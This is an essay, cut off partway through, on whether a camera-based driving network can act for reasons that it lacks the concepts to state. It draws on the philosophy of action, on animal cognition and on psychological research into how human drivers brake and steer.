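# Must a system's reasons be expressible in its users' concepts? The case of vision-based driving

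## What is being asked when someone asks a driving system why it stopped?

Research on explainable driving systems aims to explain what an automated car does in terms that passengers, engineers and accident investigators can use. This is hard for cars that drive by camera. A vision-based controller turns camera images into steering, braking or a planned path by computing with pixel values and activations, the numbers that the units of a neural network pass from layer to layer. The people in and around the car talk about ambulances, red lights and right of way. How much this mismatch matters is open to dispute. Perhaps a system can act for a reason only if it has the concepts needed to state that reason, or perhaps the car has reasons that people have trouble finding. Whether anything inside the network represents an ambulance is a separate, factual question that no definition will settle.

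*The tale of the deep learning model that failed my driving exam*, a chapter in the online textbook *Concept-based Interpretable Deep Learning in Python* by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), describes an examiner who tests two candidates on the same course. One is a young woman named Sarah, and the other is a large neural network that predicts driving actions from live camera images. At a junction where the light is green, an ambulance cuts across in front of each candidate, and both stop. When the examiner asks why, Sarah answers that she saw the green light and was ready to go, that she would have crossed if the ambulance had not been there, and that she would never cross in front of one. To learn the network's reasons, the examiner has to ask a friend who knows about AI. The friend says that the model usually stops when the mean activation of "input embedding block 42" exceeds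 173, and that it would have crossed if pixel 2,890 had had the colour value (28, 178, 111), which is a shade of green. Sarah gets her licence, and the chapter ends by asking whether the reader would give the network one.

The two answers are alike in that each contains a general rule (never cross in front of an ambulance; usually stop above 173) and a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. They differ in vocabulary and in how well the examiner could apply the rule at the next junction. A later chapter of the same book, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, concludes that the network "lacked a satisfying decision-making process" because its explanations consisted of pixel activations. That conclusion is hasty, because the friend picked only one of many possible descriptions of the network, and a process can be sound even when a description of it is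 poor. A neuroscientist could describe Sarah's stop in firing rates, and that description wouldn't satisfy the examiner either.

The same question now arises with real cars. In March 2026 a man in Austin, Texas, filmed a driverless taxi, apparently a Waymo, in the way of an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting. CBS News reported in *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* that the car inched forward without clearing the road until an officer got in and drove it away. Waymo said that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. Both accounts could be true of the same movement, but Waymo's also gives the movement a purpose, and video of the car's exterior cannot show whether anything in its software corresponded to that purpose. The local ambulance chief did not believe that the incident had affected any patient, but in July Moon (2026) reported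 in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that the US road-safety regulator had identified a pattern of such interference and was demanding that manufacturers fix it.

### How a network learns to stop

Many controllers learn by imitation. Engineers record people driving and train a network to do what the people did. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest form, behaviour cloning. The recording is a series of pairs (s, a), where s is the situation as the sensors registered it and a is what the human driver did. The network is a function π that gives an action π(s) for each situation. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the average gap between π(s) and a over the whole recording. ALVINN, a network from 1988, used this approach to follow a road with a camera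 and a laser range finder.

If the human braked while an ambulance crossed, the recording pairs the image with a braking command but does not label the ambulance. The network can reduce its error by using anything in the image that helps predict the braking, such as the ambulance's shape, its lights, or the brake lights of cars that had already stopped for it. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that misleading correlations between input and output can seriously impair what the imitator learns. A network that had learned to stop when nearby cars stop would appear to drive correctly in traffic, but would drive into the ambulance's path on an otherwise empty road.

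A modular system divides driving among separate parts for perception, localisation, planning and control. The perception part might pass the planner, which chooses the path, an entry such as "ambulance, 20 metres ahead, crossing from the left". An engineer can read the entry, change it and see whether the path differs. A strictly end-to-end system is a single network trained to turn sensor input into driving output with no hand-defined steps in between, and it contains no such entry.

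The term "end-to-end" has since come to be used more loosely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call it "overloaded" and point out that many influential systems under that name keep structured intermediate stages, such as maps of occupied space or internal slots for individual objects, and train them together with the driving. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) likewise contrasts methods that go straight from image to action with methods that also learn side tasks such as object detection. A system with an object detector may produce the label "ambulance", but that doesn't show that its braking depended on the label.

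### Three kinds of reason

Someone who asks "Why did it stop?" may be asking for any of three kinds of reason that philosophers distinguish. The terms here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent responds to it. That an ambulance is crossing is a normative reason to stop for Sarah, for the car and for a driver who is looking at his phone. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acts. Sarah's was that an ambulance was crossing. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the action happened, even if the agent doesn't know about it. Examples are that Sarah's eyes were on the road, that her brakes worked or, in the network's case, that block 42 was above 173.

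In Sarah's case, a single fact, that the ambulance was crossing, serves as the normative, motivating and explanatory reason. These reasons can differ when someone is mistaken. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place. A more ordinary example is a driver who brakes hard because she mistakes a white delivery van for an ambulance. No ambulance is coming, so she lacks that normative reason to brake. Her motivating reason is the supposed ambulance, and the explanatory reason is her mistake. Suppose the same van pushes block 42 above 173. The explanatory reason is again clear, and the normative reason is again missing. The dispute is over whether the network had anything that deserves to be called a motivating reason.

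Some philosophers hold that a fact gives an agent a normative reason only if the agent could know it, so an ambulance hidden behind a lorry would give Sarah no reason to stop until she could know it was there. On this view, what the car's cameras can detect helps determine what the car ought to do, regardless of how it decides.

The word "because" obscures some of this. In *Reasons and 'because'*, Freitag distinguishes an explanatory use, which links the action to an alleged fact, from a reason-giving use, in which the speaker expresses a belief as her reason. He concludes that reasons are mental states, which is now a minority view. When Sarah says "because of the ambulance", she is giving her reason. When an engineer says the network stopped "because of the ambulance", the engineer is explaining an event. That explanation can be true without the network having a reason, just as "the bridge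 fell because of the flood" can be true without the bridge having one.

### Concepts and explanations

This literature uses "concept" in a modest technical sense. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) starts from a relation between a set of concrete examples and a symbol, so the concept "ambulance" ties certain vehicles to a word. The user's concepts are the categories that the person asking already uses. A translation maps the machine's internal variables to those categories, and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes a test of whether it succeeds. The model's inputs and outputs are translated into terms the user understands, and she can predict the model if she can build a mental model, in those terms, whose predictions match the translated outputs. The examiner can do this with Sarah's rule but not with block 42. Philosophers often require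 more of a concept than a matching label, and whether an agent can act for a reason it has no concepts to state depends on how much more they require.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) adds the stricter condition that fixing the concepts should fix the output, so that changing the background of an image makes no difference. If the friend's counterfactual is true, the car would have driven on had pixel 2,890 been recoloured, even though the ambulance would still have been an ambulance. In that case, "because of the ambulance" fails the condition and cannot be the whole account of what determined the network's output. It could still be a large part of the account, since a network might respond to ambulances quite reliably and also be sensitive to small changes in some images.

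*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that tells someone, in whole or in part, why a thing happened, and that is "presented in an intelligible way". This suits a survey of interfaces, but it makes explanation depend on the audience. Anyone who adopts the definition has already partly accepted that an explanation must use the user's concepts. The explanatory reason for the stop, however, does not depend on whether anyone in the car could understand it.

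Intelligibility also does not guarantee that an account is true of the case. A faithful explanation names what produced the action, while a rationalisation is a plausible account that does not depend on what produced it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning: she will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If she hoovers only to annoy the neighbour but cites her busy day, she cites a reason she really had but misreports why she acted. The examiner in the story never checks whether Sarah's answer is faithful, and it might not be. If she saw the ambulance but braked because the examiner flinched, "Because of the ambulance" would name a good reason for stopping, and one she was aware of, but not the reason she stopped.

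### Three claims in one story

A reader who feels that the network should fail the exam may be relying on any of three claims. The first, about reasons, is that a driver without the concept "ambulance" cannot stop for the reason that an ambulance is crossing. The second, about explanation, is that the network may have had its reason, but nobody has explained the stop to the examiner until the account uses concepts the examiner has. The third and mildest, about usefulness, is that an account in the examiner's concepts helps with some jobs, such as granting licences or predicting what the network will do at the next junction, and other accounts may serve other jobs better.

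The claim about reasons concerns the driver's concepts, while the claim about explanation concerns the listener's. This is easy to miss in the story because Sarah and the examiner share the same concepts. Suppose a mother waits at a junction because the other car has right of way, and her four-year-old asks why they are waiting. The child lacks the concept of right of way, but it is still the mother's reason for waiting. Whether she can explain the wait without first teaching the child the concept is a separate question. So someone can accept either claim and reject the other. The textbook concludes that high-stakes fields need models with a transparent decision process. That is a recommendation about design, and the claim about usefulness is enough to support it.

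None of the three describes what is inside the network. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, is used because it carries that information, and can be wrong. Block 42 would be a representation of ambulances if its average rose when an ambulance came into view, the braking depended on that rise, and a white van could set it off by mistake. The friend would then have found the network's ambulance detector and reported it by its block number. But block 42 might instead track brake lights, or nothing that has a name. The story gives no evidence either way, and finding out would take experiments on the network. The results would bear on the claim about reasons, because a network with no state that represents ambulances is unlikely to have had an ambulance as its reason for stopping.

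### Whose concepts?

The examiner is only one of the people who might ask. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's argument that a model is interpretable only relative to a particular audience and its goals. Omeiza and colleagues divide the audiences for driving into end-users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers, and they list the forms a question can take: "What are you doing?", "Why did you do that?", "Why did you not do this instead?", and "What would you do if...?" A passenger at the junction may be content with "an ambulance is crossing". A safety driver, who shares in the driving, needs to know whether to take over. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that an engineer wants enough detail to debug the system.

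Investigators ask in different terms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph, that it braked, and that it struck the student near its front-right headlight. Omeiza and colleagues discuss a harder case from the International Telecommunication Union, in which an empty driverless car hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it happen. They would want the car's record to contain what it observed and the road rules and signs it acted on. Asking for what the car observed assumes that someone has already put the sensor data into words.

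*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) adds remote operators to the list, and a case from Austin shows why they matter. On 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The prompt used ordinary human concepts, and the assistant applied them wrongly. An investigator who asks why the car drove on can cite the assistant's answer. That explanation is faithful but incomplete, because it doesn't cover why the car needed remote help, which a parent at the bus stop would want to know.

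"Block 42" may be a familiar category to the friend in the driving-exam story. If the friend had asked, the report about its activation would have been an answer in the user's concepts. The claim about explanation therefore has to allow that the same sentence can explain the stop to one person and not to another. The claim about reasons can't vary in this way, because what Sarah stopped for does not depend on who asks her.

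## Can something act for a reason without having the concepts that state it?

The network in the driving-exam story has no word for ambulances, and perhaps nothing inside it that corresponds to one. If acting for a reason requires having the concepts that state it, the network could not have stopped for the reason that an ambulance was crossing. Philosophers have debated claims like this for decades, mostly about animals, infants and human experts. The case for this requirement has several parts, supplied by different people, and a reader can accept some without the others.

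### From reasons to beliefs to language

Many modern accounts start from Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Davidson explained an action by its "primary reason", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* entry describes as a belief paired with a desire or other "pro-attitude". A pro-attitude is any favourable stance towards actions of some kind, from a passing urge to a sense of duty. Sarah, the human candidate in the story, favours keeping out of the way of ambulances and believes that braking now will keep her out of the way of one.

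Davidson added that the pair must cause the action. People often have several reasons for an action but act on only one, and he thought that only causation could distinguish that one from the rest, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* entry explains. Sarah also wants to pass her exam and believes that stopping will help. If that pair caused her to stop, the ambulance was not her reason for stopping.

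So far language has not come into it, and an animal with beliefs and desires could have reasons too. Davidson ruled this out in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Murphy, in the course notes *Donald Davidson*, reconstructs the argument of the 1982 paper. Joined to the account of 1963, it runs as follows:

1. To act for a reason, an agent needs beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must be able to recognise that a belief of its own could be mistaken.
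3. To recognise that, it must communicate with others who respond to the same things.
4. So an agent without language does not act for reasons.

Murphy illustrates step 2 with male wasps that mate with an orchid because part of it resembles a female wasp. A man deceived by a plant in this way would have a mistaken belief, but Murphy thinks the wasp has no belief at all. For step 3, he imagines two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can then observe a response that does not fit the animal in front of them both. Davidson thought a creature could get the idea of a mistake only from another creature's responses to a shared object.

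Sarah brakes for the white delivery van, sees the lettering on its side and realises that she was wrong. When the same van pushes the activation of the network's block 42 above 173, the car brakes, then drives on after the activation falls. An engineer can call the braking an error, but nothing in the example suggests that the network could recognise it as one. On Davidson's view, the network has no belief, so it does not brake for a reason.

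Giving the network the concept "ambulance" would not change this verdict, because the network lacks beliefs of any kind. A visitor who speaks fluently but comes from a place without ambulances does meet Davidson's condition. She can stop for the reason that a van with flashing lights is racing across the junction. Her reason differs from Sarah's because she lacks the concept "ambulance".

Step 2 is the weak point. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies argues that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that evidence from developmental and comparative psychology makes the argument unsound on each meaning. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion does not follow. *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, a discussion of her paper, raises the possibility that agents need a concept of belief to justify their actions but not to have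 beliefs. A two-year-old who steps back from the kerb when a car approaches probably cannot consider whether she might be wrong about the car, but it is hard to accept that she therefore steps back for no reason.

### What it takes to have the concept "ambulance"

In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a test for the structure of thought. Under this constraint, which Clapp and Duhau quote in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, someone who can think that *a* is F must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a conception of. Evans pictured each thought as the point where two series of thoughts cross.

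The thought "the ambulance is crossing" can be varied by changing what is true of the ambulance, as in "the ambulance is parked", or by changing what is crossing, as in "the bus is crossing". A thinker who can think the original thought can therefore also think these two, provided that she has the concepts of parking and of a bus. If she cannot, her thought did not have the ambulance as a separate part, and the sentence that reports it has more structure than the thought did.

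Sarah passes this test easily, but Block 42 might not. It might be high only when an ambulance crosses in front of the car, as a single response with no component that is also active for parked ambulances or crossing buses. Good driving would not show that the network passes, because it could drive past parked ambulances and stop for crossing buses through unconnected responses. Evans took concepts to be abilities, so the test is whether the same ability is used to think of an ambulance as crossing and as parked.

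Clapp and Duhau show that the constraint can be strict or lenient, depending on what counts as being able to think something, what counts as entertaining a thought, and how many recombinations the thinker has to manage. Evans himself excluded combinations that make no sense, so a thinker need not be able to think that Caesar is a prime number or that the speed limit is parked. He also conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that human thought only approximates.

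Later philosophers have interpreted Evans's constraint differently. Peter Carruthers requires only some recombinations, and *The generality of particular thought* also defends a weak version against Evans's strong one. A network with a reusable ambulance component might pass a weak version. Elisabeth Camp requires that a creature be able to have the thought independently of any particular stimulus. The network in the story would fail that requirement because it only turns live images into driving actions. Clapp and Duhau warn that the easier the constraint is to satisfy, the less follows from satisfying it. Anyone who uses the constraint to exclude the network needs a version that most human drivers would pass.

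Evans meant the Generality Constraint to apply to theories of human thought. Camp and Carruthers made it a test of whether a creature has conceptual thought. Neither use shows that having reasons requires concepts, so without a further argument for that, a network could fail the test and still have reasons.

### Seeing the ambulance as a reason

John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) contains the best-known argument of that kind. According to Masters, in *Beyond Mythology*, McDowell wanted to explain how adult humans get from perceiving the world to believing and knowing things about it, and he claimed that conceptual rationality is involved throughout their perceptual experience. On his view, a bare sensory impact could cause Sarah to believe that an ambulance was crossing but could not justify the belief. What she sees can give her a reason only if it already has the kind of content she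 could judge to be true.

McDowell's view does not exclude people who lack the right word. A review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a volume of essays on his debate with Hubert Dreyfus, describes his view that a perceiver can remember and reason about a shade of colour she cannot name. In the same way, the visitor can think "that thing is coming straight across" and stop for that reason. McDowell requires that what she sees be available for judgement, and she can learn the word later. His thesis concerns adult human beings, and the obstacle to extending it to the network is that nothing in the story suggests the network can make judgements about anything.

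Evans and Christopher Peacocke held a different view of perception. Evans thought that a perceptual state carries information about the world whether or not the perceiver has the concepts to describe it, and that she uses concepts when she makes a judgement. Peacocke described part of what perception conveys as a way of filling in the space around the perceiver, with surfaces at particular distances and directions. Philosophers call such content nonconceptual, meaning that a perceiver can have it without the concepts someone else would use to specify it. Sarah sees how far away the ambulance is and how fast it is approaching, and she doesn't need units for either to brake in time.

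If Evans and Peacocke are right, an internal state could represent an approaching vehicle without concepts, which removes one objection to the network. But McDowell can still reply that Sarah's perception gives her a reason only because she is able to judge that things are as they look. To answer him, one would have to show that an agent can act for a reason without that ability.

### Reasons that work only in some places

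Susan Hurley argues in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) that an animal can act for reasons without having conceptual abilities. In *Making sense of animals*, a chapter with the same thesis, she grants for the sake of argument that reasons for belief need concepts, but denies that reasons for action do. By conceptual abilities she means being able to take information apart, recombine its elements and use them in any context, which is close to what Evans required. She argues that a reason can be an animal's own without these abilities, as long as the animal meets two conditions, which she calls holism and normativity.

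Holism means that the animal can try different means to the same end and use the same means for different ends, rather than having a fixed response to a given stimulus. Hurley cites work on rats by Heyes and Dickinson. Rats keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even when approaching it causes the food to be withheld, but they press a lever less once pressing no longer produces food. Heyes and Dickinson count the lever-pressing as intentional action and the approach as a mere response.

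A similar test for a car could place it where braking would block the ambulance and only driving on would clear the way. If the car brakes anyway, its braking is a response to ambulances and not a means of letting them through, which makes it like the rats' approach. If the car drives on, pulls over or reverses, depending on which clears the road, it satisfies Hurley's first condition, at least on roads of that kind.

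Normativity means that the animal can make mistakes. A thermostat also varies its output to reach a target, but nothing about it determines whether it has pursued one target badly or a different target well. Hurley suggests that mistakes become possible when a control system is complex and flexible enough and has a function, as evolution gives functions to animals. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but adds that conceptual abilities would not solve the problem either, because the same doubt about which rule an agent is following arises for people.

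Engineers train a driving network for a purpose, and braking for a delivery van is an error by the standard of that purpose. It is less clear whether the error is the car's own. Hurley accepts that an agent's reasons depend partly on its surroundings and history, so she could not dismiss the purpose just because it comes from outside the car.

Hurley also thinks a reason can be bound to one context. She raises the possibility that a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C might infer that A dominates C, but be unable to make the same inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. Her main experimental example is Sheba, a chimpanzee who was offered two dishes of sweets. The dish she pointed to went to a second chimp, and she got the other. Sheba kept pointing to the larger amount. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals she had learned, she immediately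 began choosing the smaller number well above chance. When the sweets came back, she went back to pointing to the larger amount.

Hurley thinks this suggests that Sheba had a reason to choose the smaller amount only when symbols replaced the food. Alternatively, Sheba may have known what to do all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at sweets. In a later version, where the chimps chose between sweets and a numeral, three did as well as they had with numerals alone and two performed at chance. Hurley thinks this favours her interpretation. Five animals is a small sample, but she uses the case to illustrate what a context-bound reason would look like, and her argument does not depend on the result. A driving network might likewise have a reason to stop for ambulances at junctions but not on a motorway.

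Two objections are weaker than they look. The first is that acting "in the light of" a consideration seems to require thinking about it. Niederl argues that existing analyses of this phrase require only that the reason can explain the action as the agent's reason, and that animals can meet this requirement. The second is that nobody can find a reason in a mass of activations. Hurley writes that if real neural networks turned out to be a reliable but "inscrutable bowl of spaghetti", this would not threaten rationality, because the structure of the mechanism need not match the structure of the reasons. So what the friend found in block 42 is not evidence that the network lacked a reason.

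Hurley acknowledges that part of her disagreement with the other side is verbal. She accepts that an agent who acts for a reason must be able to generalise it to some extent. Someone could call that ability a rudimentary concept and say that animals lack only full concepts. So whether she rejects the claim about reasons depends on what "having the concept 'ambulance'" includes. She rejects it if having the concept means being able to use it in any context.

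### The driver who no longer thinks about braking

Hubert Dreyfus used human skill to argue against McDowell's position. He and his brother Stuart had developed an account of how adults learn skills such as driving, which Stuart Dreyfus (2004) summarises in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*. The novice follows rules, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. The advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine. On a curved motorway exit, the competent driver considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, concludes that she is going too fast, and then decides what to do. The proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast but still has to choose between braking and easing off. The expert's foot "simply lifts off the accelerator" and presses the brake as hard as the bend requires.

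The brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The experiment suggests that skilled play can continue while a player's deliberate calculation is occupied by another task. But it tested only one player, and he may still have had some idea why he made his moves.

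In 2005 Hubert Dreyfus used this account against McDowell. He argued that an expert who is fully absorbed in what she is doing is not aware of separate objects she could reason about, and that experts generally cannot give reasons for what they do. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who developed trouble throwing because, according to Dreyfus, he had started to think about it. McDowell replied that when Knoblauch was playing well, he understood his own throw and that it was meant to put a runner out at first base, even if he paid the throw no attention.

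The reviewer of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* finds this reply inadequate because such a banal truth does not explain why the player acted exactly when and how he did. The complaint is fair, but it concerns a different question. "An ambulance was crossing" can be the true answer to why an expert driver stopped, even if she has no idea why she braked at that instant and with that force. Van Grunsven accepts Dreyfus's premise that nobody can break skilled action down into detached rules, and notes that Dreyfus goes on to conclude that its content must be nonconceptual. That further step needs more support than Dreyfus gives it, since a driver may have no rule for when to brake and still see the thing in front of her as an ambulance.

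Even the claim that experts act without thinking is open to doubt. Barbara Montero, a contributor to the volume who has danced ballet, describes dancers who deliberate and give themselves instructions while performing. The reviewer adds that highly experienced pilots seem to do more analysis than less experienced ones, and concludes that the debate as a whole rests on weak empirical evidence.

Stuart Dreyfus compared the novice, not the expert, to a computer following a program. A network trained by imitation looks more like his expert, since it has no stated rules and training has fitted its responses to many different situations. But this resemblance does not give the network reasons. Hubert Dreyfus thought absorbed skill involved neither concepts nor reasons for acting, so on his view neither the expert driver nor the network would have a reason at the moment of braking. The brothers also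 held that people become experts only if success and failure matter to them, and Stuart Dreyfus repeats John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at reaching their goal but do not care about winning.

### Whose reasons should a machine act on?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applied some of this argument to machines in a 2015 discussion of autonomous weapons, arguing that machines cannot act for the right reasons. On a theory like Davidson's, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which they deny machines have. On Thomas Scanlon's theory, it requires a belief-like attitude that something counts in favour of the action, and they deny that machines have this either. They compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who might do just what a good soldier would do without being moved by the moral reasons for it. They consider this a serious objection to such weapons,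 but one that large enough benefits could outweigh. The advantage of driverless cars, they say, would come from making fewer factual and practical mistakes than people do.

Acting for the right reasons is a higher standard than acting for a reason. Suppose Sarah stops for the ambulance only because she wants to pass the exam. She has the concept "ambulance", has beliefs and acts for a reason, but not the reason that would earn her moral credit. A network could fall short in the same way and still have a reason of some kind. So the premise that matters for the ambulance stop is that machines have no beliefs or attitudes at all. Under Hurley's conditions, this would depend on what a particular machine can do.

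Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, ask when humans remain in control of an automated vehicle. One of their criteria is tracking, which means that the vehicle's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Because these reasons belong to people, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio need no view about the machine's own reasons. They arrange people's reasons on a scale of closeness to the vehicle's behaviour, from the intention to brake, through the plan to get home, to laws and social norms. Traffic lights and traffic rules count as human reasons because they express the intentions of designers, policymakers and society.

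They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. The car responded to the driver's closest reasons, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. But it did not respond to his more distant aim of arriving safely. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road when he ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel.

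In the ambulance case, the passenger may want to get to work on time, and the people who make traffic rules want drivers to give way. A vehicle-based test of tracking would measure whether the car's stopping varies with the presence of ambulances. A network that had learned to stop when nearby cars stop would fail this test. Engineers can run this test without deciding whether the network has any concepts.

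*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* objects that the system must track normative reasons. If a car sped up because its owner wanted to beat an ambulance across a junction, it would track a human intention very well, but the ambulance would still be a reason to stop. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do speak of "relevant" reasons, and they accept that designers must make normative decisions about which reasons are relevant. The scale helps sort the candidate reasons, but it cannot show that the ambulance should outweigh the owner's wish.

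### Reporting a reason in someone else's terms

A network that lacks the concept "ambulance" may still have stopped because an ambulance was crossing, since the concept may belong only to the person reporting the reason. When the visitor stops at the junction, a local passenger can truthfully say, "She stopped because an ambulance was crossing," even though the visitor thought of it as a van with flashing lights. The passenger has correctly identified what the visitor responded to, using a concept that the visitor does not have.

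Scientists do the same with animals. In experiments that Hurley discusses, low-ranking chimps took food more often when a dominant rival had not seen where the experimenters hid it. An observer might say that a chimp went for the food "because the rival hadn't seen it". But in a different test, a helper who had missed a switch pointed to the wrong box, and chimps followed her advice. Hurley speculates from early results that chimps can take account of what others have seen when they compete for food but not when they cooperate. If so, the observer is right about the chimp's reason in the competition, although the chimp may have no general concept of seeing. Someone who assumed it had that concept would wrongly predict that chimps would ignore the helper's advice.

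The claim about reasons needs an argument about the agent. Davidson and McDowell each offer one, though neither argument depends on the particular concept "ambulance". Evans supplies a test for whether an agent has that concept, and Hurley gives grounds for rejecting the strong form of the claim about reasons. Dreyfus attacks McDowell's link between skilled action and concepts but does not show that unthinking skilled action has reasons of its own. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support a narrower conclusion about moral credit. Tracking supports the claim about usefulness, since engineers and regulators must say in human terms what a car should respond to. None of these views establishes the claim about explanation, which concerns the listener's concepts.

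An observer still can't explain an action using every true description of what prompted it. If the ambulance happened to be carrying the examiner's brother, then Sarah stopped for the vehicle carrying him, but she didn't stop because he was in it, since she would have stopped for any ambulance. The same limit applies to the network. "Because of the ambulance" is a good report if the car's stopping depended on features that distinguish ambulances from other traffic. If the car would have stopped for any large white vehicle, "because of a large white vehicle" is the better report, and the examiner would want to know that before granting a licence.

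## Can human drivers state the reasons they act on?

In the driving-exam story, Sarah says she stopped because an ambulance was crossing, and the examiner accepts that. But she also had to choose when and how hard to brake, and psychologists have found that people probably control their braking with information that few of them could name. It is worth checking how much of her own driving Sarah could explain before holding the network to her standard.

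### Braking by the growth of an image

Lee argued in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* (1976) that a driver could control her braking without knowing her distance from an obstacle, her speed or her deceleration. Information about the time left before a collision would be enough, and the eye could pick it up easily. He used a quantity called tau, which is the angle that the obstacle fills in the eye divided by the rate at which that angle is growing. Visual Expert's *Rear End Collisions* traces the relationship to Fred Hoyle's 1957 novel *The Black Cloud* and credits Lee with seeing that it mattered for driving.

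Suppose an obstacle of width w is at distance d, and the car approaches it at speed v. Unless the obstacle is very close, the angle it takes up in the driver's view is roughly w/d, and it grows at a rate of wv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/v, which is the time to contact if the speed stays the same. The width cancels out, so the driver doesn't need to know how big the obstacle is.

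The rate at which tau changes also shows whether the car is braking hard enough. A car that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/2a to stop, so it stops in time if a is at least v²/2d. While the car slows, tau changes at a rate of ad/v² − 1. Without braking, this rate is −1, because the time to contact falls by one second every second. If a is exactly v²/2d, the rate is −0.5. Constant braking will therefore stop the car in time as long as tau falls by no more than half a second per second.

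A car 20 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 10 metres per second has a tau of 2 seconds. What happens next depends on the braking:

| Constant deceleration | Rate of change of tau at 20 m | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | −0.6 | 25 m | hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | −0.5 | 20 m | just stops in time |
| 3 m/s² | −0.4 | 16.7 m | stops with 3.3 m to spare |

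A driver who followed this rule would brake harder whenever tau was falling too fast. The rule is the same whether the driver is approaching an ambulance, a lorry or a wall. Psychologists have proposed a similar rule for pigeons slowing to land on a perch.

Whether people brake this way is less certain. In *Visual Control of Braking*, Yilmaz and Warren (1995) had people use a brake to slow down as they watched a display of an approaching object. Tau changed at an average rate of −0.51 during braking, and the points at which people adjusted the brake suggested they were working to a critical value of −0.44 or −0.52, depending on the estimate. The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because any driver who brakes steadily and just stops in time will produce a rate of −0.5, whatever information she uses. Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets (2003) raised a similar objection to a later theory based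 on tau, arguing that the published results agreed with the theory without supporting it.

A better test is to remove the other information. Yilmaz and Warren sometimes showed the object on a chequered ground, which gave clues to distance and speed, and sometimes with no background. The ground made no overall difference, as Lee's theory would predict. But in later simulations, reported in *Tau(dot) as a potential control variable in visually guided braking*, Rock and Greville-Harris (2006) found that people braked worse without a ground, and no better when tau was easier to estimate. They concluded that tau cannot be the whole account. Tau is also of little use at long range, where the image grows too slowly for the eye to notice. The simulated driver documented in Eclipse's *Tau Theory* cannot perceive tau above a certain threshold.

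These researchers disagree about which information drivers use, but they all looked for the answer in records of braking, not in what drivers said about it. Sarah's account of her own braking could not have settled the question.

### Steering without knowing how

Steering is similar. In *Where we look when we steer*, Land and Lee (1994) recorded steering wheel angle and drivers' gaze direction on a winding road. Drivers relied particularly on the tangent point, the place on the inside of a bend where the line of sight just grazes the edge of the road. They looked for it one to two seconds before each bend and kept returning to it through the bend.

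The tangent point is useful because its direction predicts how sharply the road curves. For a car 2 metres from the inside edge of a steady bend, the calculated angle between the car's heading and the tangent point is about 11 degrees if the car's path has a radius of 100 metres, and about 16 degrees if the radius is 50 metres. A driver can use this angle without having heard of a tangent point.

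Kandil, Rotter and Lappe (2009) tested this theory against the rival theory that drivers look at points along their future path. Nine people drove repeatedly round the four loops of a motorway junction. Without instructions, they looked at the tangent point, and they drove more smoothly when told to look there than when told to look along their future path. In a driving simulator, however, Wilkie and colleagues found that people mostly looked at the path one to two seconds ahead. Otto Lappi's research also describes eye movements that no driver could report. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Steering Through Curves*, these movements last fractions of a second, help drivers predict the car's path through a bend, and happen without the driver's awareness.

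Changing lanes is a more surprising case, because drivers can describe what they do, but their description seems to be wrong. To move one lane to the left, a driver turns the wheel left to point the car towards the new lane, then has to turn it right, past the centre, to line the car up with the road again. If she only returns the wheel to the centre, the car continues diagonally and leaves the road.

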